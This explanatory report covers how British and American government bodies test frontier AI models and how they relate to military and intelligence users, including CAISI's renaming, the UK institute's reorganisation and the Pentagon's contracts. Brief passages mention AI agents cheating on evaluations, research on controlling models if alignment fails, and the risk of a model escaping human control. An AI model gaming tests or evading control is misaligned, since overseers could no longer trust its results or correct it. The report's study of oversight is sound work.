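# Government bodies that test AI models and also use them for the military

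## Which government bodies test frontier AI models, and which also use them for defence?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The best known are Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT. Since 2023 the British and American governments have tested frontier models for abilities that could endanger the public, such as helping someone break into a computer network or make a chemical weapon. Both governments also want these models for their armed forces and intelligence agencies. In some cases the body that tests a model also uses it, and in others the testers work alongside the users.

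Four bodies matter most here. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is part of the British science and technology ministry. Its American counterpart is a small unit of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which by October 2026 had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Energy Department, maintains the nuclear weapons stockpile. The National Security Agency (NSA) collects signals intelligence and works on cyber security. It belongs to the Department of War, the name the US government has used for the Department of Defense since 2025.

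### How testers examine a model

Four terms come up constantly, and an invented chatbot that helps people repair bicycles is enough to explain them.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. For example, a tester might ask a chatbot a hundred questions about gears and brakes and mark the answers against a key. A standard set of such questions is called a benchmark. One example is DualChem, which the company Scale AI released in October 2026 under a partnership with CAISSI. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), it is meant to help government agencies judge how risky a model is in chemistry.

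In red-teaming, experts try to make a model give harmful help or fail. For example, if a bicycle shop has told its chatbot to keep a discount code secret, the red team tries to get the chatbot to reveal it. Software can do part of this work. In a March briefing, CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026), described a CAISI system that tries attacks on a model, develops the most effective ones and measures how much effort a successful attack takes. It was built because fixed security benchmarks often make a model look more secure than it is against an attacker who adapts.

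Uplift is how much further a person gets toward a harmful or military goal with the model than without it. As a harmless example, suppose a hundred beginners try to fix a broken gear shifter using a manual, and another hundred try using the manual and the model. If 40 of the first group and 65 of the second succeed, the uplift is 25 percentage points. A model can contain a great deal of knowledge and still give little uplift if people would do about as well with the manual alone.

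Elicitation is the effort a tester makes to bring out a model's full ability. The chatbot might score 55 when a tester just asks the questions, and 80 when the tester also supplies the manufacturer's diagrams and lets it check its own work. In tests for dangerous abilities, elicitation can include removing the safeguards that make a model refuse, since a refusal reveals little about what the model could do for someone who got past it. A low score on a danger test may therefore mean that the model lacks the ability or that the tester did not try very hard, and readers cannot tell which from the score alone. High scores also need checking because AI agents can cheat on standard evaluations, a problem on which CAISI has published research.

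### Why governments test, and why they need permission

Governments already test many products that could hurt people. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) compares AI testing with car safety testing, in which a federal agency crashes cars with dummies inside, publishes the data and sets national standards. As with cars, the developer of an AI model has a product to sell, so it is poorly placed to be the sole judge of the product's dangers. Governments also have knowledge that developers lack, especially about nuclear weapons, and much of it is classified. Officials have their own uses for the results too. CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones and writes guidance for federal agencies that want to evaluate AI systems themselves.

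Anyone can buy a car and crash-test it, but most frontier developers keep their models on their own servers, so nobody outside the company can test one before release without its consent. After release, the terms of service commonly forbid attempts to break the safeguards. CAISI addresses both problems through written agreements with developers. The terms NIST listed in March 2026 were privileged access to models before and after release, confidential sharing of the results, and a waiver of the terms of service so that testers may attack the model. Later that spring, the Commerce Department announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The department had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

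Government testers need a developer's cooperation unless anyone can download the model. CAISI could test the Chinese company DeepSeek's models without asking, so the American agency needs more cooperation to test American models than Chinese ones. The need for cooperation also gives developers some leverage, because a company that disliked what a government did with its test results could offer less access the next time.

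### Three grades of military customer

"Military customer" can mean several things, and the differences affect how worried one should be. A *direct user* buys or uses models for defence, so the people who judge whether a model is dangerous work for an organisation that may need it. A body in the *same department* does not use models for defence, but it answers to a minister or secretary whose department does. A *testing partner* is outside any such department but tests models jointly with one. Its partners have no authority over it, though they may supply experts and secret knowledge and may receive the findings.

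| Body | What it tests | Who uses models for defence | Reports to | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Cyber, chemical and biological capabilities; safeguards; loss of human control | Its partner, the Ministry of Defence; no known user in its own ministry | Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology | Testing partner |
| CAISI (later CAISSI) | Cyber, chemical and biological capabilities; security of AI agents; Chinese models | Its partners, including the Department of War and the NSA; no known user in Commerce | Head of NIST and the Commerce Secretary; since autumn 2026 also, informally, the White House | Testing partner |
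| NNSA | Nuclear and radiological knowledge | NNSA itself, through its weapons laboratories | Secretary of Energy | Direct user |
| NSA | Cyber capabilities, against a classified threshold | NSA itself and the rest of its department | Secretary of War; Director of National Intelligence on intelligence matters | Direct user |

The grades can overlap. The NSA would still be in the same department as a very large buyer if it stopped using models tomorrow.

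As far as anyone outside government can tell, neither UK AISI nor CAISI buys models for the armed forces, so the question is whether their partners or superiors use models for defence. CAISI chairs an interagency testing taskforce, TRAINS, whose members include the Department of War, the NSA and the Energy Department. According to NIST's briefing, one of the taskforce's stated goals is to pass findings to national security agencies "for use in their mission space". A safety official would treat a finding that a model is good at breaking into networks as a warning, but an agency that breaks into foreign networks could treat it as a reason to use the model.

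The superiors are harder to identify because they have been changing. In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relied on a report by The Information. Every American agency in the table ultimately answers to the president, who also commands the armed forces, so the grades cover only the levels below the president, where a department has its own budget and head. A move from Commerce to the White House removes some of that separation.

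### What the Department of War buys

On 14 July 2025 the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million each (CDAO, 2025). The ceiling is the most the department may spend, and actual spending can be far lower. By comparison, CAISI, which tests models, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. The ceiling of a single award would fund CAISI for twenty years.

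The contracts paid for prototypes. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, drew on more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted, which the news site The Intercept obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The planned uses ranged from logistics and military intelligence to "warfighting". The prototypes became the basis of the tools the department now runs on its classified networks.

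Companies gained access to those networks one at a time. Anthropic was the first developer to have its models approved by the department for classified settings, and xAI became the second in late February 2026, according to NHPR's *OpenAI announces Pentagon deal after Trump bans Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI announced its own deal on 27 February, hours after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Anthropic had insisted on barring the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, while the department demanded access for all lawful purposes.

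In May 2026 the department announced agreements covering its Impact Level 6 and Impact Level 7 networks. Level 6 holds information classified up to secret and Level 7 holds highly restricted data, as Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) explained. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names eight suppliers:

- SpaceX, which had merged with xAI, the maker of the Grok models
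- OpenAI
- Google
- NVIDIA
- Reflection
- Microsoft
- Amazon Web Services
- Oracle

The department calls all eight "frontier artificial intelligence companies", though NVIDIA mainly makes chips, and Amazon Web Services and Oracle mainly provide cloud services.

No later announcement appears to have changed the list as of early December 2026, and Anthropic is not on it. A senior official said the department had moved about 90% of its classified work to other models by 10 September (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). Later that month, an appeals court upheld the company's exclusion from military contracts (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). BBC News Mundo reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools by early October (*El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de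 Anthropic*, 2026).

Most military users reach these models through a less secret system, GenAI.mil, the department's general AI portal. It had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). Versions of ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini there on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Both additions are cleared for controlled unclassified information, one step below secret material (Jamison, 2026, *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*). It is hard to know how much the armed forces depend on the portal. The department said in May that hundreds of thousands of AI agents were at work on it, but in September one official complained to Vincent of being unable to build agents there at all.

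CAISI has testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, and its taskforce partner, the Department of War, buys from the same firms. In the spring, Commerce described Anthropic's testing agreement as ongoing, although the military had already begun to drop the company.

### Independence and publicity

Safety testers usually count a model's refusal of a dangerous request as a success, but a soldier with lawful orders may see the same refusal as a fault. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found a clause seeking "minimal refusal rates" in a version of OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. OpenAI said the document was an early draft and that it had rejected the wording. A government lawyer first confirmed to The Intercept that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later.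 It remains disputed whether OpenAI ever agreed to the clause, but by the company's own account, the Pentagon proposed it.

A test's independence is easy to confuse with its publicity. A test is public if outsiders can see the result, and independent if the customer's interests can't change it. A customer with influence over the tester can change the result without anyone falsifying a number, by affecting which tests the tester runs, how hard it works to elicit the model's capabilities, or how alarming the summary sounds.

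Whether a test is independent and whether its results are public are separate questions. Suppose an army wants to buy a truck. If a civilian road-safety laboratory, whose budget and staff the army doesn't control, crash-tests the truck and files a sealed report, the test is independent but outsiders can't read the results. If the army's own purchasing office runs the test and posts every measurement online, anyone can read the results, but the people who wanted the truck chose the wall and the speed. Publishing the measurements helps outsiders detect a lack of independence, since an engineer might notice that the speed was suspiciously low, but it doesn't show them how the truck would have performed in crashes the office decided not to run.

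CAISSI recently stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and in August 2026 members of Congress began asking why. Two former government officials said in the ABC News story that by November CAISSI officials had been told to report informally to a White House office. Critics quoted in the story worry that findings could be altered or muted, mainly to serve the tech industry's interests, though a military customer could also influence findings this way. Others think that being closer to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money. Sending the staff back to Commerce would settle that argument, but it would not by itself put any reports back online.

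## What changed when the UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute?

The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute on 14 February 2025, but the institute's tests for dangerous capabilities continued much as before. The government added a team on criminal misuse, dropped bias and free speech from the institute's agenda, and publicised work with military scientists that was already under way. The larger changes, to who runs the institute, came later. In July 2026 the government broke up the science ministry, which had housed the institute since its founding, and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government.

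### The announcement

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on defence and foreign policy. He wanted the name to reflect a focus on serious AI risks "with security implications". The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, lists chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples.

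The new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. One of the team's first subjects was the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. Earlier that month the government had announced plans to outlaw AI tools optimised for making such images.

The institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. Ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee, to explain who would take over that work. The science ministry would handle bias through a grant scheme, the Fairness Innovation Challenge, and its programme on AI assurance, which helps organisations check that the AI they adopt is safe. Kyle did not name anyone who would test unreleased frontier models for bias, and the institute was the part of government with access to them.

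Ministers played down how much had changed. Kyle said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change", and a ministerial statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), described security risks as the priorities the team had "always focussed on". That is hard to square with the original remit. When the institute opened in November 2023, its stated goal was to "explore all the risks", social harms included, as eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* pointed out. The founding policy paper, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), put both safety and security in scope. (DSIT was the science ministry.)

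Kyle's claim holds up better for the tests themselves. In April 2024, ten months before the renaming, the institute tested publicly available models in four areas: cyber, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and autonomous systems, according to its *Fourth progress report*. In October 2025 a minister, Baroness Lloyd, described the institute's subjects as cyber and chemical-biological risks, criminal misuse, and autonomous systems (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025), so criminal misuse was the only addition.

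The AI Security Institute studies more than threats from criminals and hostile states. Kyle's letter also warned that risks could come "from the models themselves", and research on those risks has grown. A June 2026 job advert, *Director AISI*, listed alignment and control among the institute's research areas. Alignment research tries to make models pursue the goals people intend, and control research looks for ways to keep a model from doing harm even if alignment fails. The institute had awarded over £27 million to more than 60 teams through its Alignment Project. Some work on social effects also continued, including a large study of how AI models persuade people.

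In late November 2026 the institute wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham about AI companies using AI to build their next models. In a passage Burnham read to a parliamentary committee, the institute raised the possibility of AI building more capable AI with no human involvement (Byrne, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). It also told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). People usually mean concerns like these when they talk about AI safety, and an institute that had narrowed its work to crime and espionage would have had little reason to raise them.

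In his letter, Kyle also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". An open model is one whose developer lets anyone download it. The institute has since found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier.

### The security partners

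The partner that matters most for the institute's independence from the military is the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's science organisation. Its best-known site is Porton Down, where scientists study defences against chemical and biological weapons. According to the press release, the institute "will also partner" with Dstl, but Kyle wrote in his letter that the institute's scientists already "collaborate closely" with Dstl to assess the "dual-use scientific capabilities" of advanced AI, meaning abilities that serve both peaceful and military ends. Skill at planning chemical reactions is dual-use because it can help someone make a medicine or a poison. The partnership is therefore older than the renaming, which gave it prominence.

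Neither document explains what Dstl's scientists do in a test, and their role affects how worried one should be. If they only write questions or mark answers, they contribute knowledge but have limited influence over the result. If they choose which abilities to test or decide how a finding is worded, the Ministry of Defence helps determine the result. Dstl might also receive full transcripts showing what a model can do, which would interest a weapons scientist for reasons other than safety.

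The institute draws on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises the country on defending its networks. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency (Martin, 2026, *GCHQ appoints Paul Chichester as first Tech Fellow*). GCHQ works on attack as well as defence. When it gave a senior NCSC official a new post in December 2026, its director praised the official's experience "in both cyber defence and offence". The American NSA similarly defends some networks and breaks into others.

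The Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) is a partnership between government, universities and industry that studies what AI means for national security. In his letter, Kyle named LASR as a partner of the institute but gave it no specific task, which makes it the least visible of the partners. The Home Office has the clearest job, since it shares the criminal misuse team's research.

In the ministerial statement, the government promised to share the institute's research with allies, and the institute counts informing policymakers in Britain and allied governments among its duties. It also tells companies about weaknesses in their models so that they can fix them, and shares selected results with the public. In September 2025 Britain and the United States agreed to deepen the partnership between the institute and CAISI, including by exchanging staff. CAISI's partners include the Department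 of War and the NSA, so the institute's findings could reach American military users without passing through the Ministry of Defence.

The Ministry of Defence could also influence what counts as a dangerous AI capability, even if Dstl takes no part in testing. According to a written answer to Parliament on AI and weapons of mass destruction, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, several departments are responsible for these risks, including the Home Office, the Cabinet Office and the Ministry of Defence. The science ministry, which still housed the institute at the time, did not set the thresholds for dangerous capabilities in areas that other departments owned. The institute could measure how much a model helps with a weapons-related task, but other departments had to decide how much help was too much.

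### AI Now's objection and the government's case

The AI Now Institute, an American policy research group, criticised the Dstl partnership soon after the announcement. In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, the group's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, argued that frontier models are unsafe for military use because they have built-in cyber vulnerabilities and because adversaries can extract sensitive data used to train them. Khlaaf welcomed the AI Security Institute looking into these problems, but feared it would do so superficially and give the models "a clean chit before they are ready", which the armed forces could then treat as permission to use them.

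Khlaaf read the partnership as a sign that the government was turning towards frontier AI for defence. Kyle's letter is weak evidence for that, since the joint work it describes is about assessing dangerous capabilities and had started earlier. The worry that test results could be mistaken for general approval of a model is more persuasive. A test of whether a model can help a malicious chemist provides almost no evidence of whether it would be reliable in a military headquarters, but a busy official could easily treat a reassuring result as evidence that it would be.

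Khlaaf also wanted evaluations "insulated from industry partnerships", but the government announced a deal with Anthropic, whose models the institute tests, in the same press release that renamed the institute.

The government argues that people who understand attacks make better testers. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute, said its focus had been on security "from the start" and presented closer ties with the national security community as the next stage. The argument has some merit. A university chemist may be able to tell that a model's answer is correct but not whether it covers the step where amateurs usually fail. Someone who has spent a career defending networks can judge whether an attack written by a model would work outside a practice environment.

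The institute's record suggests that its testers are competent. By May 2026 they had found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), which described staff from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credited the institute with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released. These are the whole institute's findings, so they don't show how much Dstl or the NCSC contributed. The need for expertise also doesn't by itself justify a partnership, because a tester can borrow a specialist from Dstl without letting Dstl's parent ministry choose the tests or see every result.

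### What the government wants from the developers

Kyle's agreement with Anthropic was about using AI. The government's Sovereign AI unit negotiated it, and the two sides planned to share ideas on how AI could improve public services and speed up scientific research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he looked forward to exploring how Claude could help government agencies. In the same statement, he promised to keep working with the institute on evaluations. The government later also partnered with Google DeepMind, which Computer Weekly described as a way to give scientists access to advanced models.

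The institute has its own research memorandum with Google DeepMind, and in May 2026 it announced a collaboration with Microsoft that covers high-risk capabilities and tests of safeguards. The two kinds of agreement have different purposes, but a company negotiates both with the same government. Officials who hope to use a company's products across the public sector would have some reason to avoid a public quarrel over a bad test result even if Britain had no armed forces.

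Less is clear about military and intelligence use. The intelligence agencies were adopting AI by 2025. The UK government's *Interim Director*, an official biography of GCHQ's former chief AI officer, Adam Beaumont, credits him with work to "accelerate responsible AI adoption across the community", but does not name the models or suppliers. Neither the press release nor Kyle's letter covers what the Ministry of Defence buys, so they don't show whether the ministry buys from the companies whose models its scientists help to assess. If it does, the British arrangement looks much more like the American one.

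### Who runs the institute

Beaumont became the institute's interim director in September 2025. According to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*, the institute confirmed the appointment only after a news site asked about it. Transformer expected the choice to strengthen the institute's partnerships with the intelligence agencies. Beaumont had also advised on security and defence policy in London and Washington.

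Beaumont left after about a year. In August 2026 the institute named Henry de Zoete as director, and Beaumont went back to GCHQ, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). An official who may return to an intelligence agency has an incentive to stay on good terms with it. That is a reason for caution about such appointments, but not evidence that Beaumont softened or redirected a test.

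De Zoete comes from technology business and politics. The UK government's *Henry De Zoete* lists a start-up that helped households switch energy supplier, investments in more than a hundred other start-ups, and work as the prime minister's AI adviser in 2023 and 2024, when de Zoete helped set up the institute. By the end of November 2026, de Zoete shared the title of director with Nate Burnikell, who had joined as chief strategy officer. Both signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

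The security ties come with the director's job as well as with the person who holds it. According to the June 2026 advert, the director would be responsible for policy, operations and national security, including relations with the national security community, while a chief research officer of equal rank would lead on scientific direction. This split gives the science some protection, because the person in charge of it would not be the one dealing with the intelligence agencies. But the two would share responsibility for strategy and delivery, so the protection depends on how well they work together and what happens when they disagree.

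Officials have also combined testing with promoting AI. Oliver Ilott, the institute's founding director, became the science ministry's interim director general for AI in August 2025, responsible for both "AI opportunities" and the institute, according to the UK government's *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*. Jade Leung, who helped lead the tests as the institute's chief technology officer, kept that job and in the same month also began advising the prime minister on how to unlock the benefits of AI. Leung also advised on national security, and a minister later credited Leung with securing an AI deal between Britain and Ukraine.

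The 2026 reorganisation made this combination part of the structure of government. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) listed three responsibilities that would move to the department together: AI strategy, public-sector AI adoption, and the AI Security Institute. Ilott would lead a new AI Taskforce beside the prime minister to drive the overall strategy, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). Leung stepped back from both full-time jobs at the end of September and became vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the taskforce, as the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced.

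The Cabinet Office is separate from the Ministry of Defence, and Dstl has no known authority over the institute, so the move did not put the institute under military control. But its parent department now leads the effort to get civil servants using AI and is also one of the departments responsible for weapons risks. Like the American officials who were due to move from Commerce to the White House that autumn, the institute's staff now work closer to the head of government. This may get their warnings heard sooner, but it gives them less distance from a prime minister who might prefer different findings.

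### Money and legal power

The institute is large for a government AI tester. Its budget is roughly $80 million a year, about eight times CAISI's. According to the June advert, it had about 200 staff, more than 100 of them technical. That is enough specialists to do a lot of testing itself, whereas a tiny unit would have to rely on the defence laboratory for almost everything.

Its legal position is much weaker. The institute has operated as a unit inside a ministry, so Kyle could change its name and priorities by announcement, and a later government could move it to another department. At the time of the renaming, eWeek noted that Labour's planned AI bill would have made it an "arm's length" body, a public organisation with some distance from ministers. Asked in October 2025 whether the institute would get binding regulatory functions, Baroness Lloyd replied that existing regulators should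 oversee most AI systems at the point of use. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that a year later the government announced plans to adjust legislation as part of a wider package on AI security.

In mid-November 2026 the institute still could not force a company to hand over a model, and only new legislation could give it that power, Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote. It depends on the goodwill of developers, nearly all of them American. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading laboratories to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days.

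## What changed when the US AI Safety Institute became CAISI?

The US AI Safety Institute had military partners before it became CAISI. In November 2024, under President Biden, it set up TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), an interagency taskforce whose members included the Pentagon and the NSA. The Trump administration kept the taskforce when it turned the institute into CAISI in June 2025, but gave CAISI a different purpose. During 2026, control of the centre began to shift from the Commerce Department towards the White House.

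### TRAINS

The taskforce's founding members came from four departments besides Commerce, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The Department of Defense was represented by its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and the NSA, the Energy Department by ten of its national laboratories, Homeland Security by the civilian cyber agency CISA, and the health department by the National Institutes of Health. The institute chaired the taskforce, whose members would develop evaluations, assess risks and red-team models together. By May 2026 the taskforce had people from more than ten agencies, though NIST's briefing that March had named only the original members.

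The Pentagon's AI office also made the July 2025 awards to four frontier developers. Two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI, had already agreed to let the institute test their models before release (Insurance Journal, 2025). When the office announced the awards, it had held a seat for eight months on the testing taskforce, which the institute chaired. This gave the office a chance to use its seat to influence a test result or pick a supplier, but nobody has shown that it did either.

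NIST said the taskforce would cover nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cyber security, critical infrastructure and "conventional military capabilities", a term it didn't define. A terrorist or criminal could misuse a model in any of the first four areas, but conventional military capabilities, such as planning an artillery strike or steering a swarm of drones, matter mainly to armies. One stated aim of the taskforce was to stop adversaries from misusing American technology, so a test might measure how much a model would help a hostile army. The result would be just as useful to a friendly army.

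When TRAINS began, the institute's survival was in doubt. Defense One's *NIST sets up new task force on AI and national security* noted that Trump intended to repeal the executive order under which Biden had created the institute. Trump repealed the order on the first day of his new term, but TRAINS continued.

### Who was supposed to test what

TRAINS put into practice a memorandum that the White House had issued a month earlier, in October 2024. In it, Biden divided the testing of frontier models among several agencies:

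- The AI Safety Institute would lead voluntary, unclassified tests before release, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks and the ability of models to act on their own.
- The NSA would develop classified tests of how far a model could speed up cyber attacks.
- The Energy Department, mainly through the NNSA, would test for nuclear and radiological risks, with classified weapons information where necessary.
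- The Energy Department, Homeland Security and the institute would plan classified tests for chemical and biological threats, in consultation with the Pentagon.

Other agencies had to send the AI Safety Institute their safety test results within 30 days, as far as secrecy rules allowed. If any agency found that a model could seriously endanger the public, the institute would tell the developer. The institute also had to report its findings to the president every year.

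Under Biden, the institute could judge whether a model was dangerous, but only the agencies that wanted to use a model could judge whether it suited their national security work. For example, the institute could test whether a model would help a criminal break into a hospital's network, while the NSA would decide whether the same model was reliable enough for its analysts. This kept the institute out of purchasing, but the NSA and the NNSA, which evaluated models for their own use, also had a role in testing them for danger.

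The memorandum did address a related problem by requiring the plan for classified chemical and biological tests to include safeguards against misreading a test as "offensive capability development". A foreign government that learned of an American laboratory asking a model about nerve agents might well suspect a weapons programme. But these safeguards addressed how a test might look to outsiders, and would do little if an agency wanted the capability it was testing for.

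Trump rescinded the memorandum on 5 June 2026 and replaced it with the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), as FedScoop's *Trump issues a new AI national security memo* also reported. The new memorandum is mostly about getting AI into use. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the aim as putting the best AI systems "into the hands of America's warfighters and intelligence professionals".

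Trump addressed the new memorandum to fifteen officials, not including the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary of War, acting through the head of the NSA, and the Director of National Intelligence had until early October to submit standard methods for testing national security AI, so the agencies that use the models were to write the tests for them. The public text does not separate danger from use, as Biden did, or require agencies to send results to Commerce. A classified annex, due within 90 days, may contain further rules.

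Trump did not abolish TRAINS or CAISI in the memorandum. CAISI's instructions come from the Commerce Secretary, who had issued them a year earlier.

### The 2025 mandate

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the change on 3 June 2025. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that people had long used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said. Even so, national security is the main reason for testing under the new mandate, and the older aims have mostly disappeared.

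The institute had set out its earlier mission in May 2024. It worked on risks to "national security, public safety, and individual rights", according to a summary by ANSI, which coordinates American technical standards (*Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, 2024). NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* lists its goals as advancing the science of AI safety, spreading good safety practice and supporting other institutions working on the problem. The table compares that mission and the tasks in Biden's memorandum with what Lutnick asked of CAISI.

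| Subject | The institute, 2024 | CAISI, from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall purpose | The science and practice of AI safety | Helping industry with testing and research on "harnessing and securing" commercial AI |
| Link with developers | Government's main contact for voluntary testing | The same |
| Dangerous capabilities | Cyber, biological, chemical, autonomous behaviour | "Demonstrable risks", with cyber, biological and chemical as the examples |
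| Individual rights | Privacy, discrimination and free expression, where appropriate | No mention |
| Foreign models | No separate task in the memorandum's section on testing | Capabilities, adoption, hidden backdoors and foreign influence |
| Guidance and standards | Guidance on managing risks, including harm to society | Security guidelines and voluntary standards, with US "dominance" of international standards |
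| Work abroad | A network of AI safety institutes | Resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of US technology |
| Security partners | Defense (including the NSA), Energy, Homeland Security | The same departments, and the intelligence community as a whole |

Testing for dangerous capabilities changed least. Lutnick dropped autonomous behaviour from the list of examples, but the wording still allows for other risks as long as they are "demonstrable". That condition could matter a lot, because testers can already demonstrate that a model writes working malware but would find it hard to demonstrate the risk of a future model escaping human control before it happens. UK AISI kept autonomous systems on its agenda and expanded its research on controlling them.

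The biggest addition is the promotion of American industry. In the March 2026 briefing, NIST listed five focus areas for CAISI, none of which mentions public safety. The first was supporting the spread of AI through the US economy, and the second was shaping the international environment so that other countries adopt American AI. The others were tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment and protecting American AI from adversaries.

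These commercial aims create a conflict of interest unrelated to the military. CAISI tests American and Chinese models and is also meant to help the American ones win. It found that DeepSeek's model lagged in accuracy, security and cost efficiency, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*. That may well be correct, but CAISI's superiors would also have hoped for that result, so outsiders have good reason to want to see the methods as well as the conclusion.

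Observers disagreed about how much the renaming meant. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a post for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie quoted a statement that welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025) saw a shift from reducing long-term risks to speed and global competitiveness. The tests and military partners largely carried over, which fits the first view. Carvao's view fits the organisation's purpose, which affects the tests a small staff has time for.

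### The agreements with developers

On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It described them as new but said they built on earlier partnerships that it had renegotiated to match Lutnick's instructions and Trump's AI Action Plan. Nextgov/FCW took this to mean that the department had renegotiated earlier deals with the same three companies. Axios reported that the renegotiated agreements were those Anthropic and OpenAI had signed in 2024. Axios's account is more plausible because the institute had publicly announced those two agreements.

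All the agreements are voluntary. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

Developers often provide CAISI with versions of their models that have reduced or no safeguards. These versions are useful for testing how dangerous a model could be, but they are also close to what the Pentagon wanted when it proposed "minimal refusal rates" to OpenAI.

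Staff from across government may take part in the evaluations, and they regularly give feedback through TRAINS. So an official from the Pentagon or the NSA could work with an unrestricted model before its release and learn how their own agency might use it. NIST did not say which agencies had taken part in which tests, or whether they could use what they learned when choosing a supplier. A rule on using test findings to choose suppliers would show whether TRAINS only brings military expertise to safety tests or also gives military buyers an early look at the product.

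The agreements also "support testing in classified environments". Lutnick had told CAISI to lead unclassified evaluations, so this either went beyond the mandate or let partners with secure facilities do the classified part. Nextgov/FCW reported that the models "will be tested in classified environments", but NIST's wording means only that the agreements allow it. Testers in classified facilities can use secret knowledge about weapons or cyber attacks, but their results are much harder to publish.

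Within a week, the announcement had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. Rozen (2026), in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, found that the link led first to an error message and later to CAISI's general site. Neither Commerce nor the White House immediately explained why. The testing seems to have continued. In July, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* cited two unnamed sources who said CAISI was still testing frontier models as it always had.

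### A year of short-lived directors

The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, soon after Trump took office. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run CAISI, but he held the job for only four days.

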